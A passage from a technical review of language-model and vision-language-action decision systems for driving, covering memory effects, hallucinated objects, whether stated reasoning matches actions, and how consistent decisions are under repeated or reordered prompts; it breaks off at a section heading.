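DiLu, RESPOND and most similar systems make one decision a second in HighwayEnv. Jia and Li varied this in a small test with 20 runs per condition, and the benefit of the DiLu memory changed sign:

| Decisions per second | Change in collision-free rate with memory |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.40 |
| 1 | +0.16 |
| 3 | −0.30 |

A change of 0.40 is eight of the 20 runs, so the exact values are uncertain. The gain at one decision a second also matches the result from the luckiest set of practice drives. Still, the trend is large enough to matter when applying these results to a car. A small model on board might decide three times a second, and in this test memory made driving worse at that rate. A remote model that needs four seconds per answer would be slower than any rate tested.

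Jia and Li don't establish why the effect changes sign. Perhaps an example helps most when the car must follow each decision for two seconds, and hinders the model when it could soon correct itself.

### How far the two studies disagree

XMind's results suggest that memory prevents many collisions, whereas Jia and Li found that it usually causes more. The choice of language model could explain much of the difference. Jia and Li used GPT-4o mini, which was already a small, cheap model when OpenAI released it in 2024. XMind used GPT-6 Astra, which may be much better at telling which parts of a stored case apply to the current scene. When Jia and Li tried Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger model than GPT-4o mini, every version avoided a collision in at least 90% of the merging scenes, so there were few collisions for memory to prevent. In XMind's densest setting, there were many more, because without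 memory GPT-6 Astra still crashed in half the runs.

XMind also differs in design, because it shows the model a case only when the case disagrees with the first decision, and the simulator has tested the recommended action. Jia and Li's negative results come from merging scenes and from their own rebuilds of the older systems. Their rebuild of RESPOND reproduced only about half of the original's decisions, so they draw no conclusion about RESPOND from it. Details of a rebuild can change the score substantially, as when an early, faulty rebuild of DiLu scored 0.375 instead of 0.67.

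But experiments with stronger models still need a filler control. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the stored lessons of several agents with irrelevant text or meaningless symbols, on tasks such as using websites and answering questions. Performance mostly stayed about the same, including with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one system, removing the lessons lowered performance but replacing them with symbols hardly did, so the presence of the text mattered more than its meaning. When the researchers damaged full records of past episodes, however, performance usually dropped sharply.

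On the model's second look, XMind gives it the action labels, the preferred action, the risk and a short written reflection, which is closer to a lesson than to a full record. The second look could help by itself, because it gives the model another chance to reason. The closest thing to a control is the version in which the language model wrote the preferred action without testing it in the simulator. That version succeeded in 78.9% of runs, against 83.3% for the full system, so most of the gain didn't depend on testing the preferred action.

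Guo and colleagues could settle much of this with a few more runs. In one, the model would decide again without being given a case, and in another it would be given a case from an unrelated scene. Repeating the test with several separately built memories would show whether the gain depends on a lucky set of cases, and reporting speed for every version would show whether it depends on slower driving. Until then, XMind's result is promising but covers only one memory in one simulator. Adding memory to another system could make its driving worse.

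## Hallucinated scenes and stated reasons that do not match the action

In the brake-tap test, the prompt contained both taps and the model still failed every dangerous case, so correct information in the prompt doesn't guarantee a good decision. A model may also add things that aren't in the scene, misread a number, output an action the car can't perform, or give a reason that didn't affect its choice. Papers often call all of these hallucination, but they have different causes and need different checks.

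### Four failures behind a lorry

Suppose the car is behind the lorry again, and a motorcycle is 10 metres back in the left lane.

The model may invent an object, such as a second lorry in the left lane, or miss one, such as the motorcycle. *Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports both errors in models given videos of unusual traffic situations. Some answers described road users that didn't exist, even though the model could have answered that nothing was wrong or that it was unsure. Others described real collisions as near misses.

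The model may misread a number by dropping its minus sign. If the prompt gives a motorcycle's position as −10 metres, meaning behind the car, the model could place it 10 metres ahead. Llama 3 8B made this mistake in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024), on a task where a toy car had to climb out of a valley. It read the car's position as 0.5729 instead of −0.5729 and described the car as still far from its goal at 0.5.

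The model may choose a manoeuvre the car can't perform, which Sun and colleagues call a physical hallucination. Suppose the lorry sheds its load 15 metres in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second, and the model outputs "stop". Stopping in that distance requires a deceleration of 20² / (2 × 15), or 13.3 metres per second squared, but an ordinary car on a dry road can manage only roughly 8 to 10. Hard braking may still be the best option, but a plan that relies on stopping in time will fail.

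Finally, the model may give a reason that is true but didn't produce the action. For example, it might choose "lane changing left" behind a slow lorry and write that the lorry is slow. But it would have made the same choice behind a fast lorry, because the buffer showed that it had just chosen "left".

*Drive-P2D* (2026), a test of vision-language models, also separates some of these errors, with different labels for inventing objects, relying on the text while neglecting the image (or the reverse), and deciding from too small a part of the scene.

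### What remains when the text is correct

A correct text description of the scene removes one cause of hallucinated scenes, because the model no longer has to identify objects in an image. It can still overlook a motorcycle in the text or mention a vehicle that isn't there. But software can compare the objects in the rationale with those in the description, which is much easier than checking them against a photograph.

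The other three failures remain. The model may still misinterpret the numbers, it may lack information about how hard the car can brake, and its stated reason may still be unrelated to its choice.

No one seems to have published a count of hallucinations in text-based driving models. The closest evidence comes from *Are LLMs The Way Forward?*, which gave two models the car's speed and the correct time to collision in three lanes. In one example, the time to collision was 1.0 second in the car's own lane and the left lane, and 4.0 seconds in the right lane. The prompt's instruction was to prefer a lane change when the car's own lane was below 2 seconds and a neighbouring one above 3, but both models slowed down instead. Gemma3-12B, one of the two models, averaged zero lane changes over 100 runs in each of three settings.

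The models answered with a single digit, so the output doesn't show whether they misread the 4.0, ignored the rule or followed another line in the prompt that allowed slowing down when unsure.

Language models seem to do better when software does the arithmetic. In *From Words to Collisions* (2025), models judged collision risk from positions written as text. They were more accurate when the prompt also included the computed distances and time to collision, though they took longer to answer. *AgentDrive* (2026) offers a way to study arithmetic errors separately. It asks multiple-choice questions about driving scenes described in words, some of which require a physics calculation and others a traffic rule.

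The closest example of an impossible manoeuvre is the untrained truck model's lane change to the right from the rightmost lane. The model's low success rate reflects every kind of failure, so it doesn't show how often this one happened.

### Counting hallucinations in VLADriveBench

Much better counts of these failures exist for vision-language-action models. *VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them in CARLA: ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. Each scene had clear weather, no other traffic and one thing that mattered, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign.

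Three commercial language models read each piece of reasoning, along with the object's true type and position, and judged by majority vote whether the reasoning mentioned something that wasn't there. On 200 samples, their verdicts agreed almost perfectly with a human's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.97, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

The table gives the hallucination rate, rounded to the nearest percent, when the object was more than 20 metres away, 10 to 20 metres away, and less than 10 metres away.

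| Scene | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| pedestrian in the car's lane | 72 / 60 / 50 | 21 / 20 / 19 | 19 / 18 / 17 |
| pedestrian crossing | 36 / 55 / 32 | 3 / 2 / 2 | 4 / 2 / 4 |
| stopped car blocking the lane | 31 / 0 / 8 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / no data |
| stopped car in the next lane | 31 / 39 / 2 | 0 / 40 / 35 | 1 / 12 / 22 |
| red light | 9 / 2 / 14 | 14 / 18 / 6 | 11 / 11 / 4 |
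| green light | 22 / 12 / 7 | 8 / 18 / 4 | 8 / 15 / 2 |
| stop sign | 27 / 0 / 3 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues write that all three models did well with the blocking car, but ORION hallucinated 31% of the time when that car was far away. The zeros also come from only three drives per model through a single blocking-car scene.

ORION's true rates are higher than the table shows because the count leaves out a phantom car that ORION repeatedly lists 30 metres ahead. With the phantom car included, ORION's object list alone would give a rate of 84% for crossing pedestrians. Leaving it out makes the remaining errors easier to see, but it also hides an error that could make a vehicle brake unnecessarily.

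The Alpamayo models more often invented actions. For instance, they might describe a car parked in the next lane as overtaking. In a text system, the description would give that car's speed as zero, so software could catch the contradiction.

Model outputs can also omit objects that are in the scene. When a pedestrian was standing or walking in the vehicle's lane 10 to 20 metres away, ORION's output mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for the Alpamayo models. Within 10 metres of a red light, ORION's output gave the correct colour in only 54% of the cases where it mentioned the light.

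The comparison between models isn't quite fair, because ORION was trained on CARLA data, while the Alpamayo models were trained on data from real roads and had to drive in an unfamiliar simulator. The Alpamayo models would probably do better on real images. ORION's results look even worse given its training advantage.

### Swapping ORION's reasoning

A model's reasoning can match its actions, and so look trustworthy, without causing them. ORION's stated intention (speed up, hold speed or slow down) agreed with its action in at least 74% of cases in every scene and at every distance.

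Nguyen and colleagues then replaced the reasoning with text of their own and left everything else unchanged. These are ORION's average speeds on an empty street, over three runs each:

| Text in place of ORION's reasoning | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| none (its own reasoning) | 6.45 |
| a pedestrian is blocking the lane, so stop | 8.17 |
| the light is red, so stop | 8.18 |
| the road is clear, so accelerate | 6.35 |
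| ORION's own text from a moment when it braked | 5.43 |
| the same text with the words shuffled | 5.41 |
| the word "depicts", 150 times in each answer | 3.53 |

Telling ORION to stop for a pedestrian made it drive faster. Its text affects its driving, but apparently not through the text's meaning. The reasoning and the action probably agree in normal driving because both depend on the same camera images.

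By contrast, when Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning included stopping for a stationary car that didn't exist, the model had travelled 20 metres less than usual after 5.9 seconds. On a quiet suburban road, it got stuck in all four runs while its reasoning mentioned speed bumps and animals that weren't there. With text containing an instruction to accelerate, it finished all four runs.

That influence can also be dangerous. When the inserted text was a false statement that the road was clear, Alpamayo-1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in four of four trials and one in the middle of the lane in three of four. It always stopped when it used its own reasoning. The false text had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car, which is harder to miss in the images. A model that acts on its reasoning can also act on hallucinations in it. ORION's reasoning can't mislead it in this way, but it is useless as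 an explanation.

### Editing the reasoning of four models

In October 2026, four months after VLADriveBench, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues studied a similar question using real driving recordings. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* tested the same three models and AutoVLA on 799 scenes from the DriveLM collection and 349 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV.

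Researchers changed each model's reasoning in five ways. They deleted it, replaced it with meaningless text of the same length, inserted a decision from another scene, had a language model rewrite the decision (for example, changing "nudge left" to "nudge right"), or negated the decision with a fixed template. They then measured how far each change moved the planned path.

Any change of wording might move the path a little, so they also paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning. The effect of an edit is

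Δ = *D*(edited, original) − *D*(paraphrased, original)

where *D* is the average distance between two planned paths. If reversing a decision moves the path by 0.8 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.2, the effect is 0.6 metres. A value near zero means that changing the meaning mattered no more than changing the words.

The last column gives the change when the cameras were blanked out, as a yardstick. All values are in metres.

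| Model and scenes | Deleted | Filler | Other scene | Rewritten | Negated | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
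| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to deletion of their text than to changes in its meaning. Alpamayo-1.5 hardly reacted to deletion but reacted clearly to all three changes of meaning. Alpamayo-R1 reacted strongly only to the rewritten decision. The two Alpamayo models have the same architecture, but the newer Alpamayo-1.5 had additional reinforcement learning, which Nguyen and colleagues say was meant to make its reasoning and actions consistent.

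Manalu and colleagues call the link weak even for Alpamayo-1.5, because its largest effect is only 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That comparison is harsh, because a car without cameras cannot see the road, while a changed decision may only call for a path a metre or two to one side. The rewritten decisions moved the end of Alpamayo-1.5's path by 2.09 metres more than a paraphrase did, which is a significant change for a car passing a parked truck. It would be better to compare the effect with the distance between suitable paths for the original and rewritten decisions.

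This also helps explain why VLADriveBench found a strong link in the same model. The simulator may have increased the text's influence too, because Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on real images and perhaps relied less on CARLA's rendered ones. Nguyen and colleagues treat the effects they measured as upper bounds.

### Removing the object from the picture

The next experiment changed the images instead of the text. For example, if a model wrote that it was moving right because of a stopped truck, Manalu and colleagues erased the truck, its shadow and its reflections from every relevant camera frame and ran the model again. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA, and excluded any in which traces of the object remained.

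The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still present. That is good evidence that these mentions depended on the images.

But the path didn't always follow the new reasoning. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to nudge right around a stopped truck. With the truck gone, it reasoned that it should nudge left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues don't say how often this happened.

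### Left in words, right on the road

They also compared the direction in the unedited reasoning with the side on which the planned path ended.

| Model and scenes | Same direction | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
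| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

The Alpamayo results are at chance level. But the test measures direction relative to the car's initial heading, so on a bend it may measure the curve of the road instead of the manoeuvre. Yu and colleagues show an example in which Alpamayo-1.5 decides to nudge left around a rubbish bin, but its path ends 6.58 metres to the right because the lane curves right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moves from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matches the stated decision.

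If many of the Alpamayo scenes involve small nudges on curved roads, the test would give a result close to 50% however well the model's actions match its reasoning. AutoVLA's 7-metre gap suggests large movements such as turns, which are less likely to be confused with the curve of the road. The figure of 71 out of 155 is therefore weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's actions contradict its stated reasons about half the time. Repeating the count with movement measured relative to the lane would show whether they do.

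AutoVLA's stated decisions agree with its path 93% of the time, but this doesn't show that the path follows from its reasoning, because inserting a decision from another scene barely changed the path. The agreement may instead come from the driving instruction that AutoVLA receives along with images. An instruction to turn left could produce both the word "left" and a left turn.

*Lost in Fog* (2026) added noise, fog and other disturbances to Alpamayo-R1's camera images in 1,996 scenarios. Yu and colleagues report that the path changed 5.3 times as much when the model's stated reasoning also changed as when it did not. A change in reasoning may be a useful warning sign, but thick fog could alter the reasoning and the path separately.

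### What carries over to templates

*Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) points out that in some vision-language-action models, the path doesn't depend on the written reasoning. A template system links decision and motion more firmly, because ordinary code starts a left lane change when the model answers "lane changing left". DriveMA and Commit2Drive have to train for agreement between the two, which DriveMA does with a reward.

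An output schema does not tie the rationale to the decision. It accepts "the left lane is free" alongside "speed down" or any other template. Putting the rationale first allows it to influence the decision but does not ensure that it will. ORION also generates its reasoning first, yet the meaning of that reasoning does not affect its action.

The numbers in the prompt may affect a model's plan more than its stated reasoning does. In *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025), a small sideways shift in the text input made two driving models plan badly wrong paths. One of them still correctly wrote that it should keep accelerating and steer slightly. These models produced paths instead of selecting templates, but a text-based decision layer depends entirely on such inputs.

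Manalu and colleagues' experiments would be easy to repeat with templates. A developer could write "a motorcycle is close behind in the left lane" into the rationale field, let the model complete the decision, then do the same with "the left lane is free" and compare the results. Suppose that reversing the rationale changes the template in 60 of 100 scenes and paraphrasing it changes the template in 8. About 52 of the changes would then be due to the rationale's meaning rather than its wording. The developer could also remove the motorcycle itself by deleting a line from the scene description, without editing an image.

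In the cyclist test described earlier, the model never overtook until *CARE Drive* added human reasons, such as safety and efficiency, to the prompt. Those reasons brought its decisions closer to the experts' recommendation, although it responded to some circumstances more than others. This shows that a model can respond to reasons in its prompt, but not that the reasons it writes in its answer are the ones it used.

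### Good driving with a poor explanation

One could argue that hallucinated scenes and mismatched reasons don't matter if the car drives well. People also act on habit and explain themselves afterwards, and a passenger may care more about safety than about good explanations.

There is evidence that a driving model's stated reasons may not match its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish functional reasoning, which improves the driving, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model reached its decision. They compared Alpamayo before and after trial-and-error training on 200 samples. The planned paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

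Yu and colleagues' annotations of Alpamayo-1.5 also support the reply. They judged the reasoning unreliable in 50 of 150 cases, 43 of which included a claim that the scene didn't support. The path was unsafe in only 8 of those 50 cases (16%) and in 9 of the 100 cases with reliable reasoning (9%), a difference that could easily be chance.

A poor rationale is not good evidence that a system drives badly, and developers should judge the driving by closed-loop tests. The case for faithful reasoning is stronger in rare situations, where a model can't rely on familiar patterns. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that fitted both the scene and the action, and it responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to edited images of unusual hazards. But they point out that reasoning can pass every such consistency check and still be made up after the fact.

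The reply fails when someone uses the rationale to find out why the car did something. A plausible explanation unconnected to the decision is then worse than none, because it can lead an engineer to repair the wrong part.

### Using rationales after a crash

Suppose the car moves into the left lane and hits a motorcycle, and the logged rationale is "the left lane is free". There are at least three possible causes. The perception system may have missed the motorcycle, the language model may have ignored it even though it was in the scene description, or the model may have chosen the lane change for some other reason and added a standard justification.

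Investigators can't tell these apart from the rationale. They can identify the first by checking whether the scene description lists the motorcycle. To separate the other two, they would have to rerun the model with the original prompt, change the rationale and the description one at a time, and repeat each version enough times to allow for random variation.

When a rationale mentions an object that the sensor recordings confirm, such as a motorcycle, information about that object very probably reached the model. But the model may also have taken into account objects that the rationale omits. The Alpamayo models mentioned a stopped car in the next lane almost every time when it was far away, but only 57% to 72% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to the car no longer being relevant.

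Rationales also seem least reliable for the manoeuvres that investigators would most need explained. Yu and colleagues found reliable reasoning in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping and 40 of 52 cases of following another vehicle, but in only 16 of 42 lane changes, 3 of 10 accelerations to overtake and 3 of 8 cases of giving way. The samples are small and come from one model, but the results suggest being particularly cautious about a rationale for a failed overtaking manoeuvre.

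Training on better explanations may not be enough to fix this. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) built a dataset in which each explanation includes only the factors that motivated the driving decision and excludes events the car couldn't yet have seen. *CARE Drive* objects that annotators wrote such explanations after watching what the car did. A model trained on them might likewise learn to write convincing explanations after the fact.

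A rationale can still help investigators, since it may mention a phantom object or contradict the scene description, and they can check either against the recordings. To let them replay the decision, the car's log would have to keep the full prompt, the raw answer, the sensor data, the sampling settings, the exact model version and any safety check that overruled the decision. If the model runs remotely, the operator would also need continued access to that version, because testing a later one can't show why the original version chose to change lanes.

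## Whether the same scene gets the same decision

Replaying a logged decision helps investigators only if the same prompt produces the same answer. A decision layer should also choose the same template when the prompt changes in a way that shouldn't matter, such as listing the templates in a different order. The tests in this section keep the scene fixed and vary only the prompt, so they don't measure oscillation.

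### Four tests on a frozen scene

In the earlier example, the lorry is 60 metres ahead and the left lane is free. A developer can send the identical prompt 20 times, list the seven templates in a different order, or reword "lorry 60 m ahead in own lane" as "own lane: lorry, 60 m in front". They can also change a number by less than the sensor's error, for example from 60.0 to 60.2 metres.

The first three changes should never alter the answer. The fourth sometimes has to, because any system that picks from separate templates must switch somewhere. If a rule slows the car when the gap is below 40 metres, the answer will differ between 39.9 and 40.1 metres. Raising the gap in small steps and counting how often the answer changes can separate a threshold from erratic behaviour. A threshold produces one change, whereas "slow, keep, slow, keep" at 39.6, 39.8, 40.0 and 40.2 metres is erratic.

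### Telling guesses from order effects

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs*, define two measures that help here. Self-agreement is the chance that two answers to the identical prompt match:

*R* = Σₖ *p*ₖ²

where *p*ₖ is the probability that the model chooses option *k*. With the probabilities from the first section (67% for "left", 24% for "slow" and 9% for "keep"), *R* is 0.51, so two answers match only about half the time. To estimate *R* from *n* real calls, of which *n*ₖ chose option *k*, a developer can use Σ *n*ₖ(*n*ₖ − 1) / (*n*(*n* − 1)). If 18 of 20 answers are "slow" and two are "left", that gives 0.81.

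The flip rate is the chance that a random reordering σ changes the model's top choice:

FR = Pr[ top choice for prompt *x* ≠ top choice for prompt *x*σ ]

This compares the content of the answers, so "slow" counts as the same choice whether it is option B or option E. Three imaginary models choosing from seven templates show why both measures are necessary:

| Behaviour | Self-agreement | Flip rate |
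|---|---|---|
| always picks the same template | 1 | 0 |
| guesses evenly | 0.14 | 0 |
| always picks the first template listed | 1 | 0.86 |

The guessing model has a flip rate of zero because its probabilities are the same in every order, even though its individual answers keep changing. Developers often see only the answers, so they need to compare how often answers disagree between two orders with how often they disagree within one. If *p* and *q* are the model's probabilities under the two orders, the extra disagreement is

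(1 − Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ) − ½[(1 − Σ *p*ₖ²) + (1 − Σ *q*ₖ²)] = ½ Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

This is zero for the guessing model and positive whenever the order matters.

Published flip rates don't all measure the same thing. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) counts a question as flipped if any of several orderings changes the answer, so the rate rises with the number of orderings. If each of six reorderings had an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, 26% of questions would count as flipped.

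### Why temperature zero isn't enough

The rounding differences described in the first section remain at temperature zero. On a computer that keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server's calculation can be perfectly repeatable for a given batch of requests, but the user doesn't control which other requests are in the batch.

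A car with its own computer avoids that problem but may have another. Software often stores its work on the start of a prompt and reuses it, which changes how the remaining calculation is grouped. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines differences caused by this reuse, with each request sent alone to rule out batching as the cause. Driving prompts would suit this reuse because their rules and template list are the same every time.

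Rounding matters most when the model is uncertain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that numerical variation negligibly affected token probabilities near 0 or 1 but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8.

*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran identical prompts repeatedly at temperature zero. The number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The answers were free text, so many may have differed only in wording. Some newer models were more consistent in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), which repeated survey questions ten times at a temperature of 0.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 to 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77 on the two sets of questions.

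Temperature zero isn't always available either. According to *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline* (2025), the GPT-5 family accepts only a temperature of 1. Two identical runs generating economic scenarios produced exactly the same figure in only 53% to 58% of cases.

### Driving questions with shuffled answers

In March 2026, Chang and colleagues published a test of vision-language models that used about 2,700 human-written, four-option questions about driving videos. In the consistency part, the models received the relevant image, so they didn't have to predict anything. They answered each question four times with the options reshuffled, and scored only if all four answers were correct.

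The last column below is calculated for comparison, assuming that a model always answers a share *s* of the questions correctly and guesses the rest. Such a model is right on one trial with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/4 and on all four with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)/256.

| Model | Right on one trial | Right on all four | Expected if it knows or guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7b | 79.1% | 69.1% | 72.2% |
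| GPT-4o | 76.2% | 66.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.9% | 54.5% | 56.0% |
| CogVLM-17b | 53.1% | 29.3% | 37.7% |

GPT-4o must have changed its answer on at least 10% of the questions. Guessing could explain most of its drop, but a smaller share of CogVLM's.

But a model that picks option A whenever it can't answer would have the same expected scores as one that guesses uniformly at random. A random shuffle puts the right answer at A a quarter of the time, and four shuffles all put it there once in 256 times. The scores therefore can't separate guessing from a preference for a position. In one passage, Chang and colleagues attribute the drop to sensitivity to order, and in another they attribute it largely to guessing. Repeating each question several times in the same order would have separated the two explanations.

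The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several others are older. The questions are about things like the speed limit or the colour of a car, so they test how consistently a model reads a scene, which is only part of choosing a manoeuvre.

### Reworded questions and newer models

In November 2026, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar ran a related test, reported in *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* They gave six open models yes-or-no questions, such as whether the driver should turn on the headlights, and always took the top-scoring token. When a question was reworded without changing its meaning, the models gave the same answer 78.5% to 87.1% of the time for questions about weather, but only 55.3% to 61.1% of the time for questions about junctions, which came from another dataset. Answering by coin toss would give 50% agreement, so the junction results may be little better than chance.

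*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models, including Qwen3.5-9B, with glare, fog and blur added to the images. It reports accuracy, which can stay almost the same even when many answers change. Qwen3.5-9B scored 55.8% on one set of driving questions with clean images and 55.3% with fog. Fog may have changed very few answers, or it may have made many right answers wrong and nearly as many wrong answers right.

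Rewording an instruction can also change the score for a whole drive. *ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) changed only the navigation instructions in CARLA, for example from "Proceed ahead and make a left turn" to "Just up ahead, take a left." On short routes, this lowered the LMDrive model's driving score from 70.4 to 55.5. On longer routes, rewording raised the score from 35.6 to 40.8, and adding typing errors and odd capital letters raised it to 45.1.

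Spelling mistakes seem unlikely to improve driving. The gain may come from ordinary variation between runs, or the original instructions may have suited the model badly. The results tables don't show how much scores varied across repeated runs with the original wording, so even the 15-point loss is hard to interpret.

A decision layer that outputs only a template name could be especially sensitive to prompt wording. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that minor changes to factual questions had smaller, mostly non-significant effects when models could answer freely than when they had to answer in one token. No one seems to have published a test yet of how the strongest current models respond to repeated or reordered prompts when choosing a manoeuvre.

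### Longer lists, more flips

The best evidence on how the number of options affects consistency comes from outside driving. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, asked Qwen3-8B to match bank customers' messages to one of several purposes, then shuffled the options once. The shuffle changed 4.7% of answers when there were two options and 17.0% when there were 20. On a task of sorting newsgroup posts by topic, the rate rose from 5.3% to 18.7%.

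The flips were most common when the model was unsure. Huang and colleagues measured this uncertainty independently of order by also having the model judge each option alone. When the top option in that test had less than 80% of the probability, shuffling the full list changed more than a third of the answers, compared with 7% when it had at least 99.9%. But the model's probability for its answer from the full list was high in both cases, at 93% and 99.5%, so it was little help in predicting which answers would change.

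This suggests that decisions will be less stable with long template lists, particularly if the lists contain near-synonyms such as "maintain speed" and "normal behavior". Splitting one list of 20 combinations into four speed options and five path options may not help much. If each short list had a flip rate of 6%, and the flips were independent, at least one of the two choices would change in about 12% of scenes.

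If a car always listed the templates in the same order, the order would still bias the choice, but in the same way each time. The bias would vary again if software removed templates that don't suit the road, because deleting "lane changing left" moves every later template up one place.

Huang and colleagues' remedy, Runoff, first scores each option alone. It then compares the best few, usually at least three, in every rotation, so that each one occupies every position once. With seven templates and three finalists, the model processes 7 + 3² = 16 options, instead of the 49 needed to compare all seven in every rotation. With 45 combinations and three finalists, the totals are 54 and 2,025.

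Runoff removed every flip in Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B, taking an average of 80 and 134 milliseconds per question, respectively. It was one to two points less accurate than averaging over all rotations, and it did worst on questions that required reasoning, as difficult traffic scenes may.

Repeating an identical request doesn't test whether a model's decision depends on the order of the options. In the same tests, GPT-6 Luna gave identical answers to identical requests, but an average of 13.2% of its answers changed when Huang and colleagues shuffled the options.

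### Models with different driving styles

Changing the model or the language of the prompt can also change the decision. *Probing Large Language Models for Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Bao, Zhao and Li, 2026, *Journal of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles*) tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-405B on written scenes about merging onto a motorway, letting another car merge, following a cyclist and approaching a pedestrian. Each scene had 1,500 variations in details such as weather, distances and passenger urgency. The models chose an aggressive, neutral or conservative action at a temperature of 1.

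GPT-4o was the most cautious. When merging, it was roughly 55 percentage points more likely than Llama or DeepSeek to slow down and wait. Llama never overtook the cyclist. Near the pedestrian, GPT-4o and Llama always slowed down but kept moving forward, and DeepSeek did the same all but 72 times.

French prompts made aggressive merging roughly 14 percentage points more likely than English prompts did, and Chinese prompts made it roughly 11 points more likely. A check of the translations found no difference in tone that would explain this. The effect of Chinese is less clear when another car merges, because the paper's text reports more cautious choices with Chinese prompts than with French ones, while its coefficient table indicates the opposite.

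Bao and colleagues gave each variation only once, to one model in one language. Their results are good evidence of average tendencies, but they can't show whether GPT-4o would make the same choice twice, or how often translating a particular prompt would change the answer. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) repeated its questions about risk 30 times per condition and found that most models' answers stayed close together. For a car that uses a remote model, the practical risk is that an update makes the model's decisions less cautious while the prompt and the road stay the same.

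### 3.6 unstable decisions an hour

A low rate of unstable decisions can still add up. Suppose repeating the same prompt would produce a different template in 0.1% of cases. At one decision a second, the car makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so on average 3.6 of them would be unstable.

Most of these changes may be harmless, such as one from "maintain speed" to "normal behavior" on an empty road. If one in 100 is dangerous, a car would have a dangerous change about every 28 hours of driving. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day would have 36 a day in total, before any safety check. These would probably be concentrated in complicated traffic, where near-ties are more common.

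### A test that a developer could run

Start with 300 scenes chosen at random from recorded driving, and keep the whole prompt for each, including the recent-decision buffer. Use the same model version, temperature, output schema and server as in the car. Spread the calls over several days, since the server's load can affect the rounding. For a list of seven templates, the calls could be:

| Test | Versions of each scene | Calls per version | Calls per scene |
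|---|---|---|---|
| identical prompt | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| other rotations of the list | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| rewordings that a person has checked | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| one number, in steps within sensor error | 6 | 5 | 30 |

That makes 30,000 calls, or about 34 hours if each takes 4.13 seconds and the developer runs them one at a time. If the model gives a second answer 10% of the time, 20 identical calls have an 88% chance of revealing it, while five have a 41% chance. Five calls give little information about one scene, but the developer can average the extra disagreement between versions over all 300 scenes.

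The rotations put every template in every position without testing all 5,040 orders. Ok and colleagues point out that a flip rate measured from rotations is a lower bound, because an untested order might change the answer.

When two answers differ, the developer can run both templates from the same simulator state and record whether either leads to a collision, a near miss or a blocked road. This separates harmless differences from dangerous ones. Difficult scenes are best kept in a separate set with its own score, because mixing them in would distort the hourly rate.

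Three hundred scenes are too few to show that identical calls give different decisions less than 0.1% of the time. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent scenes, with two identical calls for each and the same decision both times in every scene.

### The same wrong answer every time

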